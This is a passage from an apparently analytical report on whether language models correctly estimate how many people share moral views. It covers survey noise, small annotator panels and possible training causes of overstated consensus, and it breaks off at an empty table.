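Including people's actual willingness in the prompt made Claude's and Llama's predictions more accurate but made GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's less accurate. People underestimated others' willingness by an average of 28.7 points. When the prompt included all the available information about a country, GPT-4o mini's predictions implied that people underestimated it by only 15.4 points, and Gemini's implied 14.2. Their predictions of perceived support were therefore 13 to 15 points too high on average. Their mean absolute errors were almost the same size, so nearly all of their errors must have been overestimates.

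The gap between perceived and actual support also varies by country. People underestimated others' willingness by 44 points in Guinea and by 13 points in France. A model that gave perceived support as its estimate of actual support would therefore make an error more than three times as large for Guinea as for France.

The models were generally more accurate for richer countries and for countries where more people use the internet, but neither factor explained more than about a quarter of the variation in any model's errors. Llama's errors were smallest in Europe and Africa and largest in South America, while Claude's were largest in Asia, so the regional pattern wasn't simply Western versus non-Western. Estimates for the United States weren't always accurate either. On 24 questions about how Americans perceive support for climate policies, GPT-4o mini was off by an average of 17 points.

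These results may understate how accurately the models can estimate public opinion. The researchers wanted to test reasoning rather than recall, so they told the models not to use any memorized survey results. A user who asks a chatbot about public opinion would normally want it to use those results.

### Groups within a country

National figures can hide large differences between groups. In the American and British samples, Zakharin and Bates found that the oldest adults scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. If the youngest adults averaged 2.5 on purity, with a standard deviation of 1, about 31 percent of them would score above the midpoint of 3, compared with 60 percent of the oldest. A model could therefore estimate the national share correctly and still be far from the correct share for both age groups.

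Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, looked for errors of this kind in the United States. They gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents, had the models answer 20 climate questions as each person, and compared the answers with the respondents' own. This is another study of climate opinion, and the models answered as individuals rather than estimating what share of people held each view.

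The models made groups look more alike than they are. They tended to overestimate concern in the less concerned groups and underestimate it in the more concerned ones. Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives support a policy, and that the groups are the same size. If a model's answers imply 70 and 50 percent, its overall figure of 60 percent is right, but its figure for each group is off by 10 points. The model also makes each group look more divided than it is, with liberals split 70 to 30 in favor instead of 80 to 20, and conservatives split evenly instead of 60 to 40 against.

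The models' answers also had 27.9 percent less variance than people's answers overall. This figure combines differences between groups with differences within them, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from each. The same loss would turn a 60 to 40 split on a yes-or-no question into a split of about 78 to 22. The models can therefore make the public look more united than it is, even when they understate agreement within some groups.

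Some errors may have exaggerated the differences between groups. Compared with their estimates for moderates, the models underestimated climate concern among very conservative people by about 8 points, which exaggerates the difference if very conservative people are in fact less concerned than moderates. The direction of the error could also depend on the model. Llama 3 overestimated conservatives' concern by 7.5 points relative to moderates, while GPT-5 underestimated it by 2.7.

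The models also made errors about groups defined by more than one characteristic. They predicted that women would be more concerned about the climate than men among White, Hispanic and Black respondents. This was true of White and Hispanic respondents, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The largest error that Kim and colleagues highlight was for very conservative Black men, whose concern the models underestimated by 19 points. Judging by the number of comparisons in the paper, there were only about 100 Black respondents. Very few of them can have been very conservative men, so this figure is much less reliable than the overall pattern.

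### Does naming the population help?

Estimates can improve when the country is named. In the World Values Survey study described earlier, naming the country raised GPT-5's scores for both Germany and China and more than halved the difference between them. But the survey covers many subjects, so the improvement on moral questions could be larger or smaller.

The models in the 48-country study still made large errors even though every prompt named a country. No prompt asked about people in general, so the study doesn't show how much naming the country helped.

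Writing the prompt in a country's language doesn't seem to be a reliable way to get a model to reflect that country's moral views. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found that changing the language didn't reproduce the differences between countries' moral judgments, and that models matched Western-type countries best. The language also may not identify the country, since a question in Spanish could be about Spain, Mexico or Argentina.

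Describing a group to a model can introduce a new error. When Kim and colleagues gave the models only a respondent's gender, the models overestimated women's climate concern relative to men's by 13.5 points. With fuller profiles that included race, the models underestimated it by 2.1 points. The models may rely more on a stereotype about women when gender is the only information they have. Someone who asks a chatbot what "women" think about a moral issue might get an answer that similarly exaggerates how much women differ from men.

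*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) tested earlier English-language models on two moral surveys, one covering 55 countries and the other 40. Training the models on the survey data improved their predictions across countries but made them less accurate about English speakers' moral norms.

Researchers could measure how naming a population affects a model's moral verdicts by asking it about the same act with no population named, then for country A and for country B. If the observed shares are 84 percent in A and 55 percent in B, the model's estimate should fall by 29 points from A to B. The estimates would understate the difference between the countries if they fell by only 10 points, and exaggerate it if they fell by 50. The scenarios of Dillion and colleagues, whose prompt left out the country, would be a good starting point.

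## How much of the gap comes from the human data?

A model can estimate a population's opinion correctly and still seem wrong, because the observed share is also an estimate. Careless respondents make a nearly unanimous public look more divided than it is, so the model seems to overestimate agreement. This typically shifts the measured gap by a few points. A panel of only a few annotators makes a divided public look more united, so the model seems to underestimate agreement. With a panel of five, the shift can be almost 20 points.

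### Careless and unstable answers

Suppose 95 percent of people think an act is wrong, but 10 percent of respondents pick one of two options at random. The attentive 90 percent contribute 0.90 × 95 = 85.5 points to the observed "wrong" share, and the random answers contribute half of 10, or 5 points. The observed share is therefore 90.5 percent, and a model that correctly estimates 95 percent seems to overestimate agreement by 4.5 points.

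In general, if *p* is the true share and *c* is the proportion of respondents who answer at random:

*observed share = (1 − c)p + c/2*

The true share minus the observed share is then *c*(*p* − 1/2). The error is largest when nearly everyone agrees and disappears when opinion is evenly split. Careless answers shrink the observed majority, so they always push the consensus gap upward. They push the agreement gap upward only when the model's answer matches the majority's. If the model gave the answer that 5 percent of people hold and correctly estimated that share, the observed share would be 9.5 percent and the model would seem to underestimate agreement with its answer.

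Researchers look for careless respondents with attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), 7 percent of respondents failed at least one of two checks, and the researchers replaced them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 1,410 participants chose between two kidney patients in up to five sessions, and 13 percent didn't pass every check. Someone who fails a check may still answer other questions carefully, so these rates are only a rough guide to *c*.

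Careful screening can nearly remove the problem. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) also used choices between kidney patients and discarded every session in which a participant failed a check. On three pairs designed to be uncontroversial, between 99.2 and 99.7 percent of answers favored the same patient. Half of random answers would have favored the other patient, so no more than 2 percent of answers can have been random.

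Dillion and colleagues describe no screening for their moral scenarios except a bot check. Careless answers would also widen the spread of ratings on their nine-point scale. If attentive people's ratings averaged −3 with a standard deviation of 1, random answers from 10 percent of respondents would raise the standard deviation to about 1.5. A model that correctly predicted the attentive people's standard deviation would then seem to understate disagreement.

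Attentive people also change their minds. On the three controversial pairs in the same study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants gave their usual answer only about 86 to 88 percent of the time over two weeks. For one pair, 63 percent of answers favored one patient. If people on both sides departed from their usual answer equally often, about 68 percent of participants usually preferred that patient. A single survey would then understate the majority by 5 points.

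Repeated answers can also show whether an even split comes from two groups with firm views or from people with no settled view. On one controversial pair, the answers split 53 to 47, but participants gave their usual answer 86 percent of the time. If they had all answered at random, the more frequent answer would have made up only about 59 percent of each person's 20 answers on average. Most of the disagreement on that pair was therefore between people.

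People sometimes change their answers because they have reconsidered, not by mistake. When Keswani and colleagues repeated scenarios about patients, participants changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often on difficult scenarios. Some seemed to simplify their decisions by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others changed in no clear pattern. The researchers argue that AI systems should follow considered changes of mind but not changes caused by fatigue or inattention.

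### Small panels

Now suppose that the public is evenly split and five annotators judge the act. Their votes can fall in 32 equally likely ways. In 2 of them all five agree, in 10 the vote is four to one, and in 20 it is three to two. The expected size of the majority is:

*(2 × 100 + 10 × 80 + 20 × 60) / 32 = 68.75 percent*

Five people can't split evenly, so the observed majority is always at least 60 percent. A model that correctly estimates 50 percent therefore seems to underestimate the majority by almost 19 points on average.

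The table compares this error with the effect of careless answers.

| True majority (%) | Observed in a large survey with 10% random answers | Expected with 5 attentive annotators | Expected with 30 attentive annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 68.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 59.0 | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 68.0 | 74.6 | 70.1 |
| 80 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| 90 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| 95 | 90.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

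Small panels mainly distort results for contested items, while careless answers mainly distort results for clear ones. A study with both problems could find that a model overestimates consensus on clear items and underestimates it on contested ones, even if all the model's estimates are correct.

Adding more items doesn't remove the small-panel error from the average consensus gap, because when people are evenly split, chance can only push a panel's majority above 50 percent. Small panels make the agreement gap noisier but don't push its average up or down, because across many evenly split items, an average of 50 percent of annotators will give the model's verdict.

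Researchers lose that protection if they select items by the observed majority. One in 16 evenly split items will get a unanimous vote from five annotators, and a researcher might then classify those items as clear. Larger panels reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The Reddit dataset of Russo and colleagues averages 32 judgments per dilemma, and with that many, about a fifth of evenly split dilemmas would show a majority of more than 60 percent.

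Panels of five raters are common in annotation research. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) draws on one dataset with 107,620 items and another with 3,057, both with five raters per item. It notes that very few public datasets both have many items and list each rater's answer separately.

### Unclear questions

A survey's answer options can change the measured level of agreement even when opinions stay the same. Suppose 60 percent of people think an act is wrong, 20 percent think it is acceptable, and 20 percent think it depends on the details. If the survey offers only "wrong" and "acceptable", the share answering "wrong" could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, depending on how the last group answers. A model's estimate of 60 percent could then look correct or up to 20 points too low. The model and the respondents need to see the same options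 for the comparison to be fair.

People can also interpret the same description differently. Dillion and colleagues studied this with their own 144 scenarios and 60 more from Schröder and colleagues (2025), who had reworded 30 older scenarios. One reworded version was "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." One respondent might assume a typo and approve of the rescue, while another might take the sentence literally. Their ratings would then differ even if they shared the same moral views.

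Participants rated how confusing each scenario was. The scenarios that Schröder and colleagues had reworded averaged 2.70, compared with 1.44 to 1.58 for the other groups of scenarios. Their moral ratings also varied more, with an average standard deviation of 1.66, compared with 1.30 to 1.37 for the other groups. Across all scenarios, confusion and the spread of moral ratings correlated at .38, so confusion accounts for about 14 percent of the differences in spread.

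The models' own moral ratings were further from the human average on more confusing scenarios, by 0.55 points for each extra point of confusion. On the scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions than for the originals. Adjusting for confusion and for the spread of human ratings reduced this difference to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so the adjusted difference could still be as large as the unadjusted one.

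Dillion and colleagues also caution that the spread of ratings reflects both noise and real disagreement. When ratings vary more, a sample's average is a less precise estimate of the population's, so a model's error looks larger. But ratings also vary more when people disagree, and models may be worse at judging those scenarios. The adjustment can't separate these two explanations for the larger error.

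Models may be able to spot unclear questions before a survey begins. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at .81 with people's ratings, compared with .31 for GPT-3.5.

### Models and people divide over the same texts

If unclear wording is a problem for both people and models, the items that people disagree about among themselves should also be the ones that models disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found this pattern in 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text discusses fiscal policy. The three researchers and 13 models independently labeled 100 texts for each task using the same written instructions.

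The researchers sorted the texts by whether two human coders agreed, then compared each model with the third coder. On the seven tasks where human coders were more consistent, the models' agreement with the third coder averaged about 0.89 when the other two agreed and 0.66 when they didn't. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people. The true difference between clear and ambiguous texts may be larger, because two coders who are both guessing will agree half the time, which puts some ambiguous texts in the group where the coders agreed.

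Rewriting the instructions for one task raised agreement among people from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also improved, but two small models did worse. Much of the original disagreement on that task therefore came from the instructions.

Moral disagreement may be harder to reduce, because even when a clearer description settles what someone did, people may still disagree about whether it was wrong. Researchers could test this by rewriting a contested dilemma, surveying people again and measuring how much disagreement remains. The study also compared only labels, not stated shares.

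Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some labels remain ambiguous. The lower limit counts every ambiguous text as a "no", and the upper limit counts every one as a "yes". In the example above, treating "it depends" answers the same way would give a range of 60 to 80 percent. If a model's stated share fell inside that range, the data wouldn't show that the model had overestimated or underestimated agreement.

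### How much of the error is sampling noise?

In the split-half test described earlier, average ratings of the moral scenarios differed by 0.23 points between two random halves of Dillion and colleagues' sample. The full sample's average should differ from the population's by about half as much, or 0.12 points, because it uses twice as many ratings and the population's average has no sampling error. Noise of that size would account for about 2 percent of GPT-5's mean squared error on those scenarios.

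Sampling noise matters more for the shares of people who chose each point on the nine-point scale. Given how much the ratings varied, a difference of 0.23 implies about 90 ratings per scenario. With that many, a model that knew the population's exact shares would still seem to misplace roughly 10 percent of answers. GPT-5 misplaced 27 percent, so sampling noise probably explains only a minor part of its error.

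These calculations cover only chance differences between respondents. If both halves contain the same proportion of careless people, or if people in both halves misread a scenario in the same way, the two averages can match closely and both be wrong. The test also can't show whether the sample differs from the public.

### Who answers

Suppose 80 percent of people under 40 and 50 percent of older people find an act acceptable. If under-40s make up 40 percent of the population, the true share is 62 percent. In a forum where under-40s make up 80 percent of users, the observed share would be 74 percent. Compared with the forum, a model that correctly states 62 percent would seem to underestimate agreement by 12 points.

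Researchers can reweight answers by age if they know each respondent's age, but they often don't know the ages of Reddit users. A sample matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, as in Dillion and colleagues' study, may still have the wrong mix of religious or political views. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* used 30 raters for each policy, divided equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats. This ensures that each group is represented, but to estimate the views of the population, researchers would need to weight the groups by their actual size.

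### When the human figure is also a guess

In some datasets, a figure that looks like the observed share of people who agree is someone's guess. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 short rules about behavior, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Crowd workers wrote the rules in response to everyday situations, many of them taken from the titles of Reddit posts. For each rule, a worker answered "What portion of people probably agree?" by choosing one of five ranges, from almost no one to more than 90 percent.

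The human answer is one worker's estimate of how many others agree, so a model's estimate can match it while both are wrong. Suppose 60 percent of people condemn an act, and a worker and a model both estimate more than 90 percent. The comparison would show no error, although the model overestimates agreement by more than 30 points.

The workers' own opinions may also affect the figure. When they labeled how good or bad the act was, they had to record the rule's judgment even if they disagreed with it. They could then show their disagreement by lowering their estimate of how many people would agree with the rule. The dataset therefore mixes workers' own views with their predictions about other people, which a test of projection has to separate.

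Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers estimate agreement with each of 400 rules. Women and people in urban areas tended to give higher estimates. Of the 137 workers who took part, 89 percent were white, and almost all had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Averaging 50 estimates would reduce the influence of any one worker, but the average would still be a guess about public opinion. To measure the share of people who agreed, the researchers would have had to ask the workers for their own verdicts. They also had the titles of Reddit posts that had attracted votes on who was in the wrong, but they didn't use those votes.

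Later research sometimes treats these estimates as facts about the public. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, describe the score as an estimate of "population-level consensus" and use it to separate contested norms from widely accepted ones. Their contested group includes judgments that almost no one is expected to share. If those estimates are right, people largely agree in rejecting these judgments, so they aren't contested. The groups would therefore be a poor basis for measuring a consensus gap, though this doesn't undermine the paper's main result about how emotional wording changes models' ratings.

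### What a sound comparison needs

The number of respondents researchers need depends on whether they want a result for one act or an average over many. For a single act on which people are about evenly split, the 95 percent margin of error is about 18 points with 30 respondents, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 385. For an average agreement gap over 100 acts, 30 different respondents per act would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

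The same people usually judge many acts, and a harsh respondent may be harsh about all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for raters' habits across items raised the best number of raters per item for comparing AI systems from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. These figures are for significance tests, so they are only a rough guide for measuring agreement gaps.

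Researchers who have only small panels can make a fairer comparison by calculating the average majority that the model's estimate would produce in a panel of the same size. If the model's estimate is 50 percent and there are five annotators, the expected majority is 68.75 percent, which can then be compared with the average observed majority. This corrects for the panel's size but not for careless answers.

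Attention checks should be hard to pass by guessing. Someone who answers at random has a one in four chance of passing two checks that each have two options. In the first example, where 10 percent of respondents answer at random, removing everyone who fails either check would reduce the apparent overestimate from 4.5 points to about 1.2. Researchers should also report the results before exclusions, because removing respondents can change the makeup of the sample.

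At least some participants should judge the same acts again a few days later, with the order of the questions and options changed. Their answers would show how much of the observed split comes from people answering inconsistently. Researchers should then ask the model about the same thing they measure in people, whether that is how people answer on one occasion or the view they usually hold.

The agreement gap also needs an uncertainty interval that accounts for which respondents and which acts were included. One way to calculate it is to redraw the respondents and acts at random many times and measure how much the average gap varies. If the average gap is 4 points and the interval runs from −1 to 9, the data don't establish that the model overestimates agreement.

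## What could make a model overstate agreement?

No experiment has shown why a model would overstate agreement on moral questions, and the published results don't establish that models generally do. There are at least six plausible causes, which would produce different errors. Experimenters have changed models' estimates of how many people agree by varying one of these causes, the model's own verdict on the question. Three others involve training, and the evidence for them comes mostly from sampling models' answers or comparing models that were already trained. The last two are little more than proposals.

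| Possible cause | Expected effect on stated shares | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict acts as an anchor | Too high for the model's verdict, even if few people share it | Experiments on stated shares, mostly with nonmoral stories |
| Training on majority labels | Too high for the majority verdict, mainly on contested acts | Experiments on sampled answers and classifiers |
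| Post-training that rewards typical answers | More uniform, but not necessarily higher | Ratings of replies, and a comparison of training stages |
| Reasoning training on problems with one right answer | Too close to 0 or 100 percent on contested acts | Comparisons of finished models, with unsigned errors |
| Confusing how wrong an act is with how many people condemn it | Too high for grave acts and too low for trivial ones | None |
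| A written record with more norms than dissent | Too high for verdicts that people often put in writing | Indirect correlations |

### The model's own verdict

After a model calls an act wrong, it predicts its next words from text that includes that verdict. "Most people would agree" may be more likely to follow than "most people would disagree", so the verdict could raise the model's estimate of agreement. This cause has the best experimental support, because Choi and colleagues changed only the option assigned to a model and its estimates moved by up to 40 points.

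Researchers can tell an anchor apart from the other causes when the model sides with the minority. Suppose 65 percent of people accept an act that the model calls wrong. An anchor might lower the model's estimate of the share who accept it to 55 percent, giving an agreement gap of +10 points and a consensus gap of −10. Training on majority labels might instead raise the estimate to 80 percent, giving an agreement gap of −15 points and a consensus gap of +15. When the model sides with the majority, both causes shift the estimate in the same direction, so researchers can't use those acts to separate them.

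To test whether a verdict anchors the model's estimate, researchers could ask it what share of people agree with a moral view under three conditions: in a fresh chat, after the model has given its own verdict, and after the prompt has assigned it the opposite verdict. If the estimate is accurate in the fresh chat and too high only after a verdict, the verdict is causing the overestimate. If the estimate is just as high in the fresh chat, a verdict in the conversation can't explain it.

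### Training on majority labels

Researchers usually build a labeled dataset by having several annotators judge each text and keeping only the label with the most votes, according to *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the three datasets the paper uses, annotators were unanimous on 86 percent of conversations checked for abusive language, 69 percent of tweets checked for hate speech, and 42 percent of tweets checked for offensive language. Keeping only the majority label therefore discards at least one dissenting vote on 58 percent of the tweets checked for offensive language.

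A model trained on such labels never sees the split. Supervised training lowers the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gives to the label in the data. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar acts, and 70 percent of people condemn each one. If it keeps every vote, the average loss is:

*−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)*

Suppose 70 of 100 people label an act "wrong", and let *q* be the model's probability of "wrong". If the dataset keeps all 100 labels, the loss is lowest when *q* is 0.70. If it replaces every label with the majority's, the loss is −log *q*, which is lowest when *q* is 1, so the model learns to answer "wrong" every time. This overstates agreement by the minority's share, here 30 percentage points, so the error is largest for acts that divide people most evenly.

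Standard accuracy scores don't measure whether a model overstates agreement. Several models that Machidon and colleagues tested matched the annotators' majority on more than 90 percent of everyday moral acts, but they would have scored the same whether they expected majorities of 55 percent or 95 percent.

There is experimental evidence that the form of the labels matters. Muscato and colleagues cite studies in which models fine-tuned on the proportion of votes did better than models fine-tuned on majority labels. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small chat models on individual people's answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They measured how often two answers sampled separately for the same question match. For a yes-or-no question on which a share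 *p* answers "yes", that probability is:

*p² + (1 − p)²*

Before the training, three of the four models had median rates 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as people's. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a ratio of 1.6 would mean that the model's answers split about 89 to 11. After training on enough survey answers, all four models came close to a ratio of 1. Skobelev and colleagues also show mathematically that supervised training can leave answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and has no built-in tendency to make them too uniform.

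These experiments changed models' own answers, not their estimates of how many people agree. Labeled datasets are also only a small part of a chatbot's training. To test whether majority labels inflate estimates, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same moral dilemmas, one with majority labels and one with every vote, then ask both what share of people would condemn new acts. If majority labels do inflate estimates, the first copy should give larger majorities, especially on contested acts.

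### Post-training that rewards typical answers

People who rate chatbots' replies may prefer text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it is one reason post-trained models repeat themselves.

They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. As a measure of how typical each reply was, they used the probability that a base model (one with no post-training) gave to its text. Their model of the ratings is:

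*reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability) + noise*

The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. α would be zero if raters didn't care about typicality, so people rated more typical replies as more helpful. Typicality may not be the cause, though, because typical replies may also be clearer or better organized, and matching the pairs on correctness doesn't rule that out.

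Preference training then raises the model's reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. When several answers are equally good, the best solution is to raise the base model's probabilities to a power and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

*new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β*

Suppose a base model answers "wrong" 60 percent of the time and "acceptable" 40 percent, and raters consider both answers equally good. If γ is 2, the split becomes 69 to 31. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1 (a hypothetical value), γ is 6.7 and the split becomes 94 to 6.

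#### Narrow answers or inflated estimates?

The same formula predicts that estimates will become more consistent, but not that they will rise. When a user asks what percentage of people would call an act wrong, training sharpens the distribution of numbers the model might give. Suppose the base model would reply "50" 20 percent of the time, "60" 45 percent and "70" 35 percent. With a γ of 6.7, the trained model would reply "60" about 84 percent of the time, but its average estimate would stay at 61.5. Typicality bias could raise the average only if the base model's most likely answer is already above its average. If that answer is also above the observed share, part of the error existed before anyone rated a reply.

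Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can give a narrow range of answers when asked repeatedly and still state a broad distribution. When they asked models to name a US state, the models kept answering California or Texas. When they asked for all the states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet's figures closely followed how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Asking for several answers with their probabilities, which they call verbalized sampling, also brought simulated donations to a charity closer to what people had given. Similarly, Dillion and colleagues found that the shares GPT-5 stated were much closer to people's moral ratings than its own repeated ratings were.

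So typicality bias may explain narrow answers, but there is little reason to think it explains inflated estimates. It may not be the main cause of narrow answers either. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The base model scored 45.4 percent for variety. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8 percent after supervised training on example replies and 10.8 percent after preference training. About 70 percent of the loss therefore came before raters' preferences could have any effect. Skobelev and colleagues cite research that found the largest loss at different stages in different model families.

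Most of the variety that verbalized sampling adds may come from asking for more than one answer, rather than from having the model state probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that just asks for all the answers to a question. On one set of simple questions, with up to 1,000 answers, GPT-4o found about 92 percent of the possible answers with the original verbalized sampling prompt and 91 percent with the plain request in the same position.

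Researchers could test whether typicality bias affects a model's estimates of public agreement by asking a model like Tulu 3, after each training stage, for its own verdict and its estimate of how the public splits. If preference training only makes verdicts more typical, the model's repeated verdicts should become more uniform while its average estimate of the public's split hardly changes.

### Reasoning training on problems with one right answer

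Developers train many reasoning models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's answer to a math or coding problem is correct. This could teach a model to look for a single answer even when asked how people are divided. Its estimates of the share of people who hold a view would then be too close to 0 or 100 percent, causing small errors on questions where most people agree and large errors on contested ones.

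*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested this with direct estimation, though not on moral dilemmas. The three tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions in online comments, and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies. The researchers split the emotion task into positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, making five datasets in total. Each prompt included the annotation guidelines, told the model to consider possible disagreement, and asked what proportion of annotators would choose a given label.

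The study compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which it classed as trained with verifiable rewards, to models built on the same base models but trained on human preferences. The models came in five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The preference-trained models answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

#### The two measures

The study uses the correlation of variance to measure how well a model identifies texts that divide people. This is the correlation, across texts, between *p*(1 − *p*) and *s*(1 − *s*), where *p* is the observed share for a label and *s* is the stated share. The other measure, distance, is the average absolute difference between *p* and *s*.

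Correlation and average distance reveal different errors. If the observed shares of disagreement for two texts are 40 and 50 percent and the model's estimates are 10 and 20 percent, the correlation is perfect, but the average distance of 30 points shows that the model greatly understates disagreement. A model can also have a small average distance but fail to identify which texts are contested, which the correlation would show.

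The researchers tested models on 1,000 random texts from each dataset to see how they did on a normal mix. They also tested them on 200 contested texts from each dataset. A text counted as contested if at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority made up at least a third of the votes.

#### Results

On the contested texts, the models trained with verifiable rewards came closer to the annotators than the preference-trained models did in only 18 percent of matched comparisons. The table shows the average distance from the annotators, in percentage points, across the five model sizes when the prompt contained no labeled examples. The averages are this report's own calculations.

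| Contested texts | Preference-trained, no reasoning | Preference-trained, with reasoning | Trained with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| Mean | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.6 |

These averages are less one-sided than the 18 percent figure. The models trained with verifiable rewards did worse on all five datasets than preference-trained models that reasoned step by step, but better on four of them than preference-trained models that didn't reason. When the prompt included five labeled examples, the mean distance for the models trained with verifiable rewards rose to 26.4 points, the largest of the three groups.

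On the random texts, the models trained with verifiable rewards had the smaller distance in 62 percent of comparisons. The paper reports no significant advantage on these texts, but its table marks this result as significant. These models were not significantly better or worse at identifying which texts divided people. With no examples in the prompt, the correlation of variance averaged between .22 and .24 for all three groups, so none was good at it.

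A model whose estimates are too extreme would show this pattern, doing relatively well on random texts, where annotators often agree, and badly on contested ones. But other errors could also produce it, because the distances measure only the size of an error, not its direction.

On contested texts, though, a large error usually means the model has overstated the majority. If the annotators split 60 to 40, a model that is 25 points off puts the larger side at either 85 or 35 percent. An estimate of 35 percent implies a 65 percent majority on the other side, so both estimates overstate the majority. If all the contested texts had split 60 to 40, a mean distance of 24.6 points would imply an average consensus gap of at least 4.6 points. A model that always answered "50 percent" would have been off by at most 17 points on any contested text, so every average in the table is worse than that guess.

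Even so, random errors alone can produce a positive consensus gap of this kind, because on evenly split items an error in either direction makes the majority look larger. The way the researchers picked the texts also inflates the gap. If 80 percent of all possible annotators agree on a text, a panel of five would still split three to two about a quarter of the time. A model that correctly stated 80 percent for such a text would seem 20 points too high compared with the panel's 60 percent.

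#### Is the training to blame?

The researchers suspect that training with verifiable rewards, not reasoning itself, makes the estimates worse. Step-by-step reasoning brought preference-trained models closer to the annotators in 70 percent of comparisons on the contested texts. Making the DeepSeek models reason for longer, by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", rarely made a significant difference. If reasoning were the cause, longer reasoning should have made the estimates worse.

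The researchers also read the reasoning behind 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its preference-trained counterpart, gave different estimates. In 85 percent of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's took account of annotators' different backgrounds. This fits the proposed cause, but 40 cases chosen because the models differed can't show how common this pattern is.

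The comparison can't isolate the effect of reward type, because the two groups of models also differed in other ways, and the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models learned mainly by imitating the large model's written reasoning. Models trained to reason can still make good estimates. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and the shares it stated were more accurate than those of the other three models that Dillion and colleagues tested on moral scenarios.

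*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* includes a smaller comparison of post-training methods on a clearly moral question. The researchers put their questions about reporting crimes to OLMo, a family of open models. They tested models trained to follow instructions and models trained to reason, each with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The four versions differed widely in how often they predicted that people would report the crime. Two predicted it in 75 and 78 percent of cases, and the other two in only 11 and 13 percent. The four versions called reporting right in 58 to 99 percent of cases. One version predicted that people would report the crime in 75 percent of cases but called reporting right in only 58 percent.

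The researchers conclude that post-training and model size together affect how much a model's answers about what people should do differ from its predictions of what they do. They suggest that post-training may push models toward answers about what ought to happen. But they left out the base models because those don't follow instructions reliably enough, so the comparison can't show the overall effect of post-training. The pattern also varied with model size. As in the main experiment, they didn't ask how many people would share the model's verdict.

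A cleaner test would give two copies of the same model equal amounts of training, one with verifiable rewards on math problems and the other on human preferences. Both copies would estimate how people split on the same moral acts. If training on single answers is the cause, the math-trained copy should overstate majorities on contested acts and do about as well as the other copy on clear ones.

### Confusing how wrong an act is with how many people condemn it

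"Almost everyone thinks this is wrong" and "people think this is very wrong" are different claims, but both go with strong condemnation. A model might therefore use the seriousness of an act as a guide to the share of people who condemn it. Two hypothetical acts show what would happen:

- Helping a dying parent end their life at the parent's request: 70 percent of people condemn it, and those who do give it −4 on the moral scale from −4 to 4. The other 30 percent give it 1.
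- Leaving a shopping cart in the middle of a parking space: 95 percent condemn it, but give it only −1. The other 5 percent give it 0.

The average rating is −2.5 for the grave act (0.70 × −4 + 0.30 × 1) and −0.95 for the trivial one (0.95 × −1 + 0.05 × 0). Fewer people condemn the grave act, even though its average rating is much worse. A model that estimates agreement from how serious an act is might give the shares in this table.

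| Act | Average rating | Observed share condemning (%) | Stated share condemning (%) | Consensus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
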